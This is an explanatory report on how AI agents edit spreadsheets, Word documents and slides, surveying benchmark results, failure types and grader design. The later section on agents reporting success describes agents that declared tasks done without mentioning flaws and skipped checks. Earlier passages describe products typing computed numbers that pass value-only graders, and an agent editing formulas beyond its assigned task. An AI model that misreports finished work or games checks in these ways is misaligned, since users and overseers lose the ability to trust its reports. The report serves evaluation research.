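Agents that work through code can avoid dragging, but they may have to adjust each formula's cell addresses themselves. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to change a VLOOKUP formula in G3:G58. It wrote a Python loop that assembled the 56 formulas as text, each with its own row numbers. The code mishandled the quotation marks in the formulas, and the attempt failed. The researchers then added a tool that takes the first formula and a range and adjusts the addresses, much as Excel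 does.

### When a typed number looks like a formula

In the June example, a typed 200 and =SUM(C2:C4) look the same in C5 until someone corrects one of the figures. If the 52 becomes 60, the true total is 208. Some formulas update only partly. The table shows what C5 displays after that correction and after a second one, which changes the 18 to 20.

| Content of C5 | At first | After 52 becomes 60 | After 18 also becomes 20 |
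|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| =130+52+18 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| =SUM(C2:C3)+18 | 200 | 208 | 208 |
| =SUM(C2:C4) | 200 | 208 | 210 |

A grader that reads only the value in C5 gives full marks to all four. Looking for an equals sign catches only the first. Changing one figure and recalculating catches the first two, but it catches the third only if the grader also changes C4.

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) uses a version of this method. It has 912 questions from online Excel forums and 2,729 spreadsheets, about three per question. The grader tries each solution on several spreadsheets, so a solution that works only for one set of numbers should fail.

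A typed number isn't always an error. The instruction in the June example is only to fill in C5, and the agent in Artificial Analysis' illustration does that by typing 200. An invoice should keep the exchange rate from the day it was issued, even if the rate changes later. *Skill Transfer* tells agents to write formulas when the workbook has to update, and allows fixed numbers when the user explicitly asks for them. *DUET* (2026) goes further and tells agents to put rates, thresholds and anything else the user may want to change in their own labelled cells. If an agent writes =B2*0.065 instead, the user has to find and edit the 0.065 in every copy of the formula when the rate changes.

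### Agents that don't click

When an agent working through the screen fails a spreadsheet task, it is often unclear whether the interface or the spreadsheet was the problem. In *From Task to Tutorial* (2025), OpenAI's Operator completed 26.6% of Excel tasks by using the screen. The researchers point to the precise selections and drags that Excel requires, but some of the failures could equally have come from wrong formulas. Formula errors are easier to isolate in agents that edit the file through code, since those agents can't misclick.

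*SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) tests agents on large business workbooks. It has 321 tasks, which average 11.8 sheets and 594 cells to change per task. Finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks, and two others checked each one by solving it independently. The agent gets a command line, a tool for viewing the workbook and up to 50 turns.

For most tasks, the partial score is the share of the cells needing changes that end up with the right value. The success rate counts only tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right, including those the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models:

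| Task type | Tasks | Average number of cells to change | Cells right | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 100 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making charts | 24 | 88 | Not scored | 62.5% |

According to the website of Ma and colleagues, charts have a separate rule and count as correct if they meet more than 70% of the points on a checklist. Over all 321 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.9%, GPT-5.2 26.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.7%. The five open models scored between 7.2% and 17.1%.

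The agent's errors must come in clusters, as one would expect when it writes one wrong formula and copies it across a row. If errors in different cells were independent, the agent would have completed far fewer of the financial models. With 1,165 cells, it would need to get about 99.9% of them right to complete even 31% of the models perfectly. In the 66 financial models that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't complete, it got about 84% of the cells right on average, so a user who checks only a few cells could easily miss the bad ones.

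Fixing someone else's errors was the hardest task, because the agent isn't told which cells are wrong. The researchers planted ten kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 86.6% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong plus or minus sign, 56.5% when it was a missing or misplaced dollar sign, and 39.5% when it was a number typed into a formula. It corrected only 18.4% when cells showed error messages such as #REF!, which means that a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. These errors are the easiest to see, but one broken reference can cause error messages across several sheets, and the agent has to trace them back to the source.

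### Why the formulas were wrong

The researchers sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 into six types:

| Type | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Insufficient inspection | Edited the workbook before exploring it enough, and missed something important |
| Wrong target selection | Chose the right operation but applied it to the wrong cells or sheet |
| Task misunderstanding | Pursued the wrong goal |
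| Format or output error | Had the right values but used the wrong format or produced an invalid file |
| Turn limit | Ran out of turns |
| Other | Failed for a rare or unclear reason |

Agents failed most often because they inspected too little or selected the wrong target. This ranking of causes is approximate, because the researchers used another AI agent, Claude Code, to label the failures and allowed only one main cause for each.

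In one case, the agent had to fill six groups of empty cells in a financial model of a bank. It wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares to get the book value per share. The definitions were correct, but the agent hadn't checked which rows of the workbook held the figures or how similar rows were calculated. Only 3 of the 73 cells were right. The agent also broke working calculations by filling some cells that had to stay empty.

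In a model of Procter & Gamble, the agent made almost the opposite mistake and relied too much on a neighbouring formula. It had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity. The row below, which calculated a different ratio, added long-term and short-term borrowing, so the agent added them too. The expected formula was =F90/F103, with long-term borrowing only, but the agent wrote =(F95+F90)/F103, which in one cell gave 0.459 instead of 0.227. The error is hard to notice because analysts define this ratio in different ways, and someone who knows the agent's definition might approve the formula.

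Agents can also find an error and leave it in place. In a financial model of the car-repair chain Monro, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified three double-counting errors but fixed only two. It had grouped the third with patterns that were ambiguous, although two lines of the balance sheet were clearly taking their figures from the same cells. One total came out at 1,259 instead of 1,094.

Another task was only to change font colours, which in this workbook showed whether a cell held a typed number, a formula or a link to another sheet. The agent also started correcting formulas, and it skipped many of the colour changes. In one cell, it changed −0.3 to 0.3 when it should have turned the text blue.

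The grader compares calculated values, so a number typed in place of a formula should pass if it equals the expected result. The grader may also reject a reasonable solution that differs from the reference workbook.

### Building a workbook from scratch

MBABench, which appeared in May 2026, is better suited to finding numbers typed in place of formulas. Yen and colleagues took tasks from financial modelling competitions and a training course, and the agent has to build a complete workbook for each, such as a ten-year model of a company that an investor wants to buy. An AI judge compares the workbook with a reference solution and assesses whether the formulas would still work if the assumptions changed and whether a colleague could follow them. The judge agreed with experts on 92% of 408 judgments.

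The agents labeled "GUI" in this study are commercial products, such as Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, that have no programming interface. A script operates their web pages to submit the task and collect the workbook, but the products aren't GUI agents in the sense used here. Yen and colleagues couldn't see how the products edit the file, so the results don't measure how well an agent clicks on cells.

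Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro often typed numbers where the workbook needed formulas. The numbers were usually correct, so the products had apparently done the calculations elsewhere and copied in the results. Claude's web version did this in a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. If someone changed an assumption in that workbook, the results wouldn't update, and a reviewer couldn't check how the agent had reached them.

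A wrong range can also give the right number. In one task, Claude's web version had to add up the last four quarters, but its range was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answer matched anyway. For example, suppose five quarters are 25, 26, 25, 24 and 25. The first four and the last four both add up to 100. If someone then corrects the latest quarter to 30, the right formula gives 105, but the wrong one still gives 100.

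To test the judge, Yen and colleagues planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge caught all six errors in ranges and all five typed numbers, but neither of the two missing dollar signs. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the judge agreed with the experts about dollar signs in all 12 of the agent workbooks they compared. Still, missing dollar signs could be harder to catch, because a formula such as =B5*B1 is correct in its own row and causes trouble only if someone copies it. The judge therefore has to work out whether anyone is likely to copy the formula.

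Scores fell as tasks became harder. On easy tasks, which don't require deep financial knowledge, the best agent was Claude Code, with 92.4 out of 100. On medium-hard tasks, the best was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with 72.6. The same model also did much better in Anthropic's or OpenAI's own product than in the simpler program Yen and colleagues wrote, so a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge.

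### Which errors remain without pointing?

An agent that writes code can still put things in the wrong place. *Back to the Future* (2026), which tests agents on creating workbooks, sorted 1,858 failed attempts by seven models that used Python. In 62.3% of them, the content had the wrong shape, which usually meant most of it was missing. In 26.2%, the content was there but in the wrong cells, and in 11.6% the values were wrong. The last figure probably understates how often formulas were wrong, because a grader can't check the values in a missing table.

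Code also introduces technical errors, such as the mishandled quotation marks in the VLOOKUP task. But for the strongest models, only 3% to 5% of tool calls failed, and these failures had little connection with the scores.

Most of the remaining errors come from not understanding the workbook well enough. The agent refers to the wrong cells, or uses a definition that the rest of the workbook doesn't share. It types fixed numbers where the values should update, and sometimes it changes cells it should have left alone. A GUI agent can make all of these errors too, and it can also misread digits or click the wrong cell.

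Errors are much less common in small tasks. GPT for Work, which sells an AI tool for Excel, ran its agent with Claude Opus 4.7 on 400 tasks from the original SpreadsheetBench. The company reports 30 misses in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. It considers 19 of them defensible answers to ambiguous requests and the other 11, less than 3% of the tasks, real errors. The company may be judging its own product generously, but all 30 misses together are only 7.5% of the tasks.

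The newest models still have trouble with larger workbooks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for GDP.xlsx, which tests whether models can follow evidence across a workbook and give answers a professional could rely on. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra 22.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's short browser tasks.

Scores depend heavily on the type of task and how it is scored. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), in which agents build financial models, with 76.7% in October 2026. The same model scored 23.1% on GDP.xlsx, so neither figure can serve as a general error rate for spreadsheets.

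## What goes wrong with document layout and slides?

An agent that types a number where a spreadsheet needs a formula leaves a file that looks right but is built incorrectly. Word documents and PowerPoint slides allow many more errors of this kind, because most of their visible layout is also structure in the file.

### How can a page look right and be built wrongly?

Suppose a report has five headings and the agent has to add a sixth, "Risks". The existing headings use Word's Heading 1 style, a named set of formatting that Word can apply to any paragraph. The agent types "Risks" and makes it bold, larger and blue, so all six headings look the same.

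But Word normally builds a table of contents from the heading styles, so the updated table lists only five headings. If the user later changes Heading 1 from blue to green, "Risks" stays blue. A blind reader who uses a screen reader to jump from heading to heading will miss it. None of this is visible in a screenshot of the page. The best clue is the Styles gallery on the Home tab, which highlights the style of the current paragraph, but the agent has to click in the heading and check the ribbon to see it.

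Other parts of a document have the same weakness:

| What the page shows | Built by hand | Built with Word's own feature | When the difference appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered list | Typed "1.", "2.", "3." | A list | Someone inserts an item in the middle |
| A page number | A typed "3" in the footer | A page-number field | The reader reaches page 4 |
| "See Figure 4" | Typed text | A cross-reference field | Someone adds an earlier figure |
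| A chapter on a new page | Nine blank lines | A page break | Someone deletes a line above it |

A field is text that Word generates automatically, such as a page number or a table of contents. If the agent types a missing section, such as "Risks", into the table of contents, the entry will disappear when Word next updates the field.

Word also applies some structure automatically. When someone types "1." and a space, Word usually starts a numbered list and numbers the next paragraph. An agent that types the whole list in one action, including the numbers, can therefore end up with "2. 2. Budget".

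Margins, page orientation, columns, headers and footers belong to sections, which are stretches of the document separated by section breaks. To turn one page sideways for a wide table, the agent needs a break before the table and another after it. Without them, it turns the whole document. Deleting a break can also change the layout, because Word keeps a section's settings in the break at its end. The text above the deleted break takes on the settings of the section below. Headers can also be linked from one section to the next, so an agent that corrects chapter 3's header may change chapter 2's as well.

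Text also moves after almost every edit. If the agent adds a line to the first paragraph, everything below moves down by one line, and a click planned from the earlier screenshot lands one line above its target. The agent can avoid this by working from the bottom of the page upwards or by taking a new screenshot after each edit.

### How well do agents edit Word's structure?

In November 2026, *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues) tested this distinction. Its grader opens each finished document in Word and reads the properties of the objects in it, such as a paragraph's list number or a shape's rotation. It compares them with those in a reference document and checks that certain other things haven't changed. An agent fails if it types bullet characters instead of creating a list, even though the page looks almost the same.

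The benchmark has 546 cases with a single edit, which cover 231 Word commands, and 96 cases that combine several edits. The agents could edit the document by any method, but all eight were coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the results don't measure how well agents edit by clicking. Three people did the same tasks. The table shows the pass rates in percent.

| Model | Single edits | Combined edits | All 642 cases |
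|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| People (average) | 85.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.2 | 39.6 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.9 | 40.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4 | 31.2 | 47.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 47.3 | 29.2 | 44.5 |

Claude Opus 5 was slightly better than the people on single edits and much better on combined ones. The other scores are a weaker measure of skill at editing Word documents than they seem, because some systems often delivered no usable document. Gemini 3.8 Flash delivered nothing in 41.7% of cases, which accounts for nearly all of its failures, and the files it did produce were usually right.

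On average, the eight systems did best on tables (83.2%) and paragraphs (81.1%), which included tasks such as merging cells and setting indents. They did worst on pictures (44.9%), SmartArt diagrams (50.7%) and page structure (53.8%), which includes headers and footers.

Park and colleagues examined the 59 valid but incorrect documents from Claude Opus 5. Of these, 39.0% had the right object with the wrong setting, such as footnotes numbered 1, 2, 3 instead of a, b, c. Another 33.9% had the wrong internal structure, and 11.9% lacked something the task required. In 6.8%, the agent changed the wrong thing, such as the colour of a SmartArt shape instead of the text inside it. A few of the failures are harmless. In some equations, for example, the agent inserted an invisible character after "sin" or "ln".

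Agents seem to have separate trouble with edits that affect each other through the layout. In 13 of the combined cases, a later step depends on an earlier change to position, alignment or text wrapping. For eight of these cases, GLM-5.2 had passed every component edit when tested separately, but it completed only two of the eight when it had to do the edits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 76.9% of all 13. These rates are rough because there are so few cases, but it is hard to attribute GLM-5.2's result to not knowing the individual commands.

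Users often don't spell out the formatting they want. They might, for example, paste in a table and expect it to look like the others. For *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) took real Word documents from the web, reset one object in each to its default formatting, and asked agents to restore it. Each of the 280 tasks comes in three versions. One lists every change, another names an object whose formatting the agent should copy, and the third names only the object that needs fixing. Every document contains at least one object of the same type with exactly the right formatting, so an agent can always find the answer.

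Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models, completed 62.9% of the tasks when the instruction listed the changes, 77.1% when it named an object to copy, and 40.7% when the agent had to find the pattern itself. Ding and colleagues suggest that copying settings from one object to another by program is easier for an agent than translating a written list into the right parameters. Finding the object to copy is much harder. The typical document has 11 or 12 objects of the same type, about four-fifths of them with different formatting. In 42.9% of the tasks, the matching object the researchers chose is on another page, so an agent that works from screenshots would have to scroll there and back.

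People scored 50.0%, 43.3% and 34.0% on the three versions, lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on each, probably more because of the scoring than their skill. On the version with listed changes, people got 85.1% of the individual settings right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 82.3%, but a task counts as complete only if every setting is right. The same rule helps explain why tables were the hardest objects here and the easiest in Park and colleagues' single edits. Merging two cells is one operation, while restoring a table's formatting means getting the borders, shading, alignment and fonts right in many cells.

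### What happens when a task requires many edits?

A real formatting job usually involves dozens of small requirements. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, which has tested more than 110 million candidates. Of these tasks, 66 are in Word, 65 in Excel and 69 in PowerPoint. The grader checks 7,118 separate criteria. In one Word task, for instance, setting a certain phrase in the right font is worth 0.8 points out of 100.

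They tested models in two ways, both through code. In the single-turn test, the model saw the task and screenshots of the document and wrote one Python program, with no chance to run and correct it. In the other, a coding agent had up to an hour to write, run and repair programs, and could also control Office directly through its automation interface. The table shows the average percentage of points earned.

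| Setup | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one program | 30.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one program | 41.6 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 42.3 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 |

Solutions that exam candidates had shared online scored 95.5%. People tend to share their better answers, so this score is a check that the grader accepts good work, not a measure of how ordinary candidates perform.

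Many of the single-turn failures had little to do with layout. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs that crashed in 38.5% of the tasks. Crashes almost disappeared with the coding agents, which mostly failed by choosing the right object but getting a detail wrong. Lv and colleagues blame such errors for 97.4% of the points that Codex lost without a crash. They labelled the errors mainly from the grader's reports, so this group may also include requirements that the agent misunderstood. The most common wrong details were internal file properties, the names of built-in options, colours and units of measurement.

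Both coding agents did worst in Word. In one Word task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a single program that inserted the built-in "Blank (Three Columns)" footer. It built a similar footer from scratch and lost points because the grader checks for Word's own template. A GUI agent might find this job easier, because a person can choose the footer from a gallery in two or three clicks, while a program has to identify the template by its exact internal name. Animation was the worst category for the single-turn models for much the same reason. The best of them met 26.7% of the animation criteria, compared with 59.1% for tables.

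Repeated repairs can also spoil work that was already right. Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5's single program on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because a later correction damaged a good document.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) looks more closely at what such agents damage. Its agents, too, work through code or document commands. The benchmark has 210 tasks on Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, in four levels: 50 require one edit, 40 require several, 60 require a longer series of steps in one file, and 60 combine several files. The grader looks for real headings, real tables and working formulas, and checks that the rest of the file is intact.

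The best setup, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written instructions for each file type, completed 67.1% of the tasks. The tools mattered a lot, since GPT-5.5 completed only 13.8% when it was limited to a fixed set of document commands. The 68.8% in the exam study is a partial score, so it isn't comparable to the 67.1% here.

Across all the models and setups, success rates fell steeply as tasks grew longer. In PowerPoint, agents completed 40.0% of the tasks with several edits but only 12.9% of the longer ones. They completed 20.3% of the longer tasks in Word, 23.3% in PDF files and 5.8% in Excel. These averages include many weak models and the restrictive setup, so the strongest agents did considerably better.

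Jiang and colleagues describe three ways in which the agents failed:

- Losing track of the document: the agent completes each edit but leaves pages, slides or sheets in the wrong order, or loses something it should have kept.
- Shallow checking: the agent accepts a file that looks plausible, although a formula or heading level is wrong.
- Destructive editing: the agent makes the visible change but breaks the structure underneath, such as a style, a bookmark or a table.

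Shallow checking was the largest group. However, the counts are based on which of the grader's checks each file failed, and a wrong heading level could fit either of the last two groups. The counts are therefore better evidence of what was wrong with the files than of whether the agent checked them.

In the clearest example of destructive editing, an agent made a PowerPoint slide look as if its table had changed but did not properly update the real table underneath. Someone who clicks on the table to add a row finds the old table. The grader detects this because it searches the slide for a real table and reads its cells.

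The grader itself misses some damage. A reviewer agreed with 122 of its 128 verdicts. In one of the six disagreements, the agent put the slides in the right order but changed their dimensions, and the grader passed the file because it had no check for slide dimensions.

### Why are slides hard to edit with a mouse?

Objects on a slide can overlap, and a click selects the one on top. If an empty text box covers part of a picture, an agent that clicks there to select the picture gets the text box instead, which may have no visible outline until it is selected. PowerPoint's Selection Pane lists every object on the slide by name, so the agent can select the picture from the list, but the names are often unhelpful ones like "Picture 7".

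Grouped shapes can also cause errors, because the first click usually selects the whole group and a second click selects the shape within it. An agent that tries to delete one arrow from a grouped diagram by clicking it once and pressing Delete removes the entire diagram.

The effect of a formatting change also depends on whether the agent has selected a text box or placed the cursor inside it. If the agent selects the box by its border and sets the font size to 20, all the text in the box changes. If the cursor is at the end of the text instead, the existing text may stay the same and only newly typed words appear at size 20. The font-size field shows 20 in both cases.

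To place objects on a slide, the agent has to turn a vague description into exact positions. A widescreen slide is 960 points wide. If it takes up 800 pixels of the screenshot, each pixel covers 1.2 points, so a text box that lands 5 pixels off is 6 points, or about 2 millimetres, out of line. This would go unnoticed on an otherwise empty slide, but it looks careless in a row of four boxes. The Align commands avoid the problem by calculating the position, if the agent has selected the right boxes.

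Models also have trouble judging a layout as a whole. *PPTBench* (2025) found that they often misaligned or overlapped elements, and struggled to combine a picture of the slide with a written description of its layout. This weakness is separate from poor aim, since an agent can put a box exactly where it intended and still cover a caption.

Much of what appears on a slide is stored in the slide master or a layout. The master holds the fonts, colours, logo and footer for the whole presentation. Each layout, such as "Title and Content", inherits from the master and adds placeholders, which are boxes with prompts such as "Click to add title". An agent editing a slide may click on a logo repeatedly without selecting it because the logo is on the master.

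A slide's structure also matters for text. If an agent deletes the title placeholder and puts the title in an ordinary text box, the slide looks normal, but the title is missing from PowerPoint's outline view and won't move if the user switches to a layout with the title on the left. Similarly, an agent that pastes a new logo onto all 30 slides leaves the user with 30 logos to replace next time.

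Animations are the extreme case because a still picture of the slide doesn't show them. Bullet points can appear together or one by one, on a click or automatically, and the slide looks the same during editing. One check written by Gandhi and colleagues for PPT-Eval requires text on a references slide to fly in from the left when the presenter clicks. PowerPoint's Fly In effect normally starts from the bottom, so an agent that only chooses the effect gets the direction wrong. It would have to open the effect's options or play the animation to find out.

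### How well do agents edit real slides?

PPT-Eval tests GUI agents on slide editing, using 12 presentations on subjects from medicine to aerospace. Its 120 tasks consist of 51 easy ones (such as changing a slide's background colour), 39 medium ones (such as sorting a table) and 30 hard ones (such as rearranging a slide into three columns and writing the third from scratch).

To find realistic tasks, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 explore the presentations and propose 471, which six people narrowed down and edited. They dropped part of one task because it required changing the slide master, which PowerPoint for the web didn't allow.

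The table compares the agents with five people and with an agent that edited the file through code. The scores are in percent.

| | Tasks completed | Partial score | Easy tasks completed | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 90 | 88 | 78 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with code | 62 | 81 | 80 | 63 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 57 | 56 | 38 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 53 | 55 | 42 | 17 |
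| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 38 | 49 | 47 | 35 | 20 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 28 | 42 | 40 | 25 | 11 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24 | 36 | 36 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16 | 27 | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14 | 23 | 18 | 12 | 11 |

The same model did far better with code than through the screen on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, it completed 30% with code and 35% through the screen, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Some hard tasks need features that programs can't easily reach, such as SmartArt. The model still earned a higher partial score on hard tasks with code, 61% to 48%, so it often completed most of a task.

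Across all 120 tasks, failed attempts through the screen also earned only about 22% of the marks on average, while failed attempts through code earned about 50%. A user could repair many of the failed attempts made through code but would have to redo most of those made through the screen.

The comparison reflects more than the interface, however. The code agent's instructions required it to reopen its finished file, check every requirement and try again up to three times if something was wrong. They also warned it about common mistakes, such as counting slides from 0 instead of 1. The step limit probably cut off some screen-based attempts too, since Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 25.5 of its 30 steps on hard tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 15.9 and completed half as many tasks, so it may often have stopped too soon.

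Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on tables, shapes and text, while Claude Sonnet 4 did especially well on slides with unusual layouts. OpenAI's model did well on shapes, tables and images but poorly on layouts and animations. The Qwen models managed some tasks with text, shapes and images but did much worse on tables, animations and unusual layouts.

OpenAI's model nearly succeeded at adding slide numbers to every slide except the title slide. It found the right dialog and turned on the footer, but it didn't tick the box for slide numbers, and it scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the same task. In another task, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram about time-sharing. It put the new circle in the wrong place and didn't update the part of the diagram that shows how the processors take turns.

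Placement counts heavily in PPT-Eval's scoring. One task asks for a text box above the word "prostomium" in a diagram, explaining that term for part of an earthworm's head. In one attempt used to test the grader, the explanation was good but the box was near the bottom of the slide, and the attempt scored 0.67. An attempt gets that score when it meets two of three critical requirements and has no other faults.

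The grader is less reliable when a requirement is a matter of taste. One task was to add suitable emojis beside the names of social classes. A person considered the result perfect, but the grader gave it 0.5. It marked the result down for the position of the emojis and for using a king as the symbol of a classless society, though the emoji was a farmer. Such disagreements make 100% an unrealistic target, and may be one reason why even people completed only 88% of the easy tasks.

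The agents in PPT-Eval use models from 2025, and the leading models of December 2026 score far higher on Artificial Analysis's short tasks. But they may not score as high on PPT-Eval, which also tests things a fixed program can't easily check, such as whether a new table gets in the way of existing content or a new diagram makes sense.

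## Why do agents report success when the file is wrong?

An agent that leaves a row out of a sum or puts a text box in the wrong place can still fix the file if it notices the error, but it often ends the task instead. In December 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis, agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations in 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points. The prompt had asked them to finish once they believed the work was complete.

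Agents report success when the file is wrong partly because the screen doesn't show everything that matters about the file, and partly because of how they check their work, if they check it.

### What can a screenshot hide?

Pillai and colleagues, who built Desktop-Delta Bench in July 2026, describe the state of a computer at step t as a combination of five parts:

s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)

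Here v is what the screen shows, and h is hidden application state, such as keyboard focus, the clipboard and unsaved changes. The persistent part, p, consists of the stored files. The process part, r, covers whether the program is running or has frozen, and the task part, c, contains the user's instructions and corrections. A screenshot is a rendering of this state:

o_t = R(s_t)

The agent receives o and has to infer the rest. Suppose it has typed 200 into C5 in a desktop spreadsheet program. This is the state just before and just after it saves the file:

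| Part of the state | Before saving | After saving |
|---|---|---|
| Visible (v) | C5 shows 200, and a small mark in the title bar indicates unsaved changes | C5 shows 200, with no mark |
| Hidden (h) | The program holds an unsaved change | The program holds no unsaved change |
| Persistent (p) | C5 is empty in the stored file | C5 contains 200 in the stored file |
| Process (r) | The program is running normally | The program is running normally |
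| Task (c) | The user wants C5 filled in and the file saved | The user wants C5 filled in and the file saved |

The grader opens the stored file to check whether it contains the work. The agent works from screenshots, and a screenshot taken when the work is in the file may differ by a single character from one taken when it is missing. That character can become unreadable when the agent's program shrinks the image.

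Better vision would help with that character, but it can't distinguish a typed 200 from a formula that returns 200, because the two look identical in the cell. To tell them apart, the agent has to act, for example by clicking the cell and reading the formula bar.

The picture can also change when nothing important has happened, for example when a cursor blinks. And each screenshot shows only one moment. When someone presses Ctrl+S on an Excel file in LibreOffice, a dialog may appear with a choice of file formats. If an agent takes its last screenshot just before the dialog appears, it sees a finished sheet, but LibreOffice hasn't saved the file because the dialog is still open.

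### How does the final check go wrong?

Some agents don't check at all. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to add three labels at set times in the audio editor Audacity, save the project and export the labels to a text file. The agent placed all three labels correctly, used an export dialog and declared the task done. Looking in the folder would have shown that the text file didn't exist.

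A user asked one of the agents studied by Kodandaram and colleagues to save a Word document as a PDF. The agent found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked Save. The dialog already showed the right file type, so an agent that only checks whether the requested option is selected would find nothing wrong. This mistake is easy to make in Office because some controls, such as Bold, take effect at once, while many dialogs change nothing until the user clicks OK, Save or Insert.

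Other agents judge the result from the screen, which can hide an error in the file. In an example from *OpenComputer*, an agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed "alpha beta" into the first. Spreadsheet programs let long text spill into an empty neighbouring cell, so the result can look almost right, especially in a reduced screenshot with faint grid lines.

A check can also repeat the original mistake. In the Supplies.xlsx example, an agent that reads 52 as 62 enters 210 instead of 200. If it reads 62 again when it checks the sheet, its total matches and the check passes. If the agent misread this digit at random 5% of the time, it would make the same mistake twice in a row in only 0.25% of cases. But if it misreads the digit every time, checking again won't reveal the error. Many errors seem to recur in this way, since a large share of the points that four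 models lost in tests by Artificial Analysis came from items they got wrong in every attempt.

Agents may also accept a confirmation message as proof that a task succeeded. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The test software sent back a false success response, and the agent declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. In an Office program, a "Saved" message is usually true, but it only means that the program stored the file, including any errors in it.

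Agents also struggle to stop at the right time. In the 431 commands that GPT-5 only partly completed for Kodandaram and colleagues, it carried out an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before failing. The average for Qwen3-VL, the weakest model, was 53.0%. A file in that state can easily look finished. In more than a sixth of its 431 cases, GPT-5 stopped too early or kept going without making progress.

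An agent can ruin correct work by continuing after the task is finished. One agent was asked to create a new sheet in Excel. It created the sheet but didn't give the "done" signal that ends a task, and it kept clicking the same control, which added more sheets. Each click worked, so the agent got no error message that might have made it stop.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports similar behaviour in embodied agents, which move around a space and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required result in 399 attempts but didn't report it in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further movements. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success only four times.

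### Can models tell what has changed between two screenshots?

To check an action, an agent has to compare the screen before and after it. Desktop-Delta Bench tests this ability with 2,013 examples from recordings of people doing office work on Linux.

In 463 of the examples, the model gets three screenshots in shuffled order and has to sort them by time. In 105 of these sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to reject it without being told which sets contain one. In the other 1,550 examples, the model sees the screen one second before and one second after an action. It has to name the type of action and its details, such as where the click landed or which keys the person pressed.

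The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, correctly ordered 65.1% of the three-screenshot sets that had no decoy. Three screenshots have six possible orders, so a random guess is right 16.7% of the time, or 8.3% if the guesser must also consider the six possible answers that include a decoy.

Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently tell which screenshots belonged to the same job, but had trouble telling which came first. In its best run on sets with a decoy, it identified the decoy in 97.1% of sets but gave the full correct answer in only 51.4%. After rejecting the decoy, it therefore put the other two screenshots in the right order about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

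The table compares six of the eight models. The second column gives the OSWorld scores that Pillai and colleagues list. The third covers all 463 sets, with no description of the task. The action scores are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if the model recognises every action of a given type and never mistakes another action for it.

| Model | OSWorld score (%) | Sets sorted correctly (%) | Clicks (F1) | Drags (F1) | Exact keys identified (%) |
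|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.0 | 64.1 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3 | 54.4 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2 | 38.7 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 38.4 |
| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 80.4 | 26.3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 39.1 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 15.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 28.1 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 8.0 |

All the models recognised clicks much better than drags. The best drag score is 0.76 in the paper's summary but 0.75 in its detailed results. The models were worst at identifying which keys someone had pressed. This could matter for office work, because shortcuts such as Ctrl+S often leave little trace on the screen.

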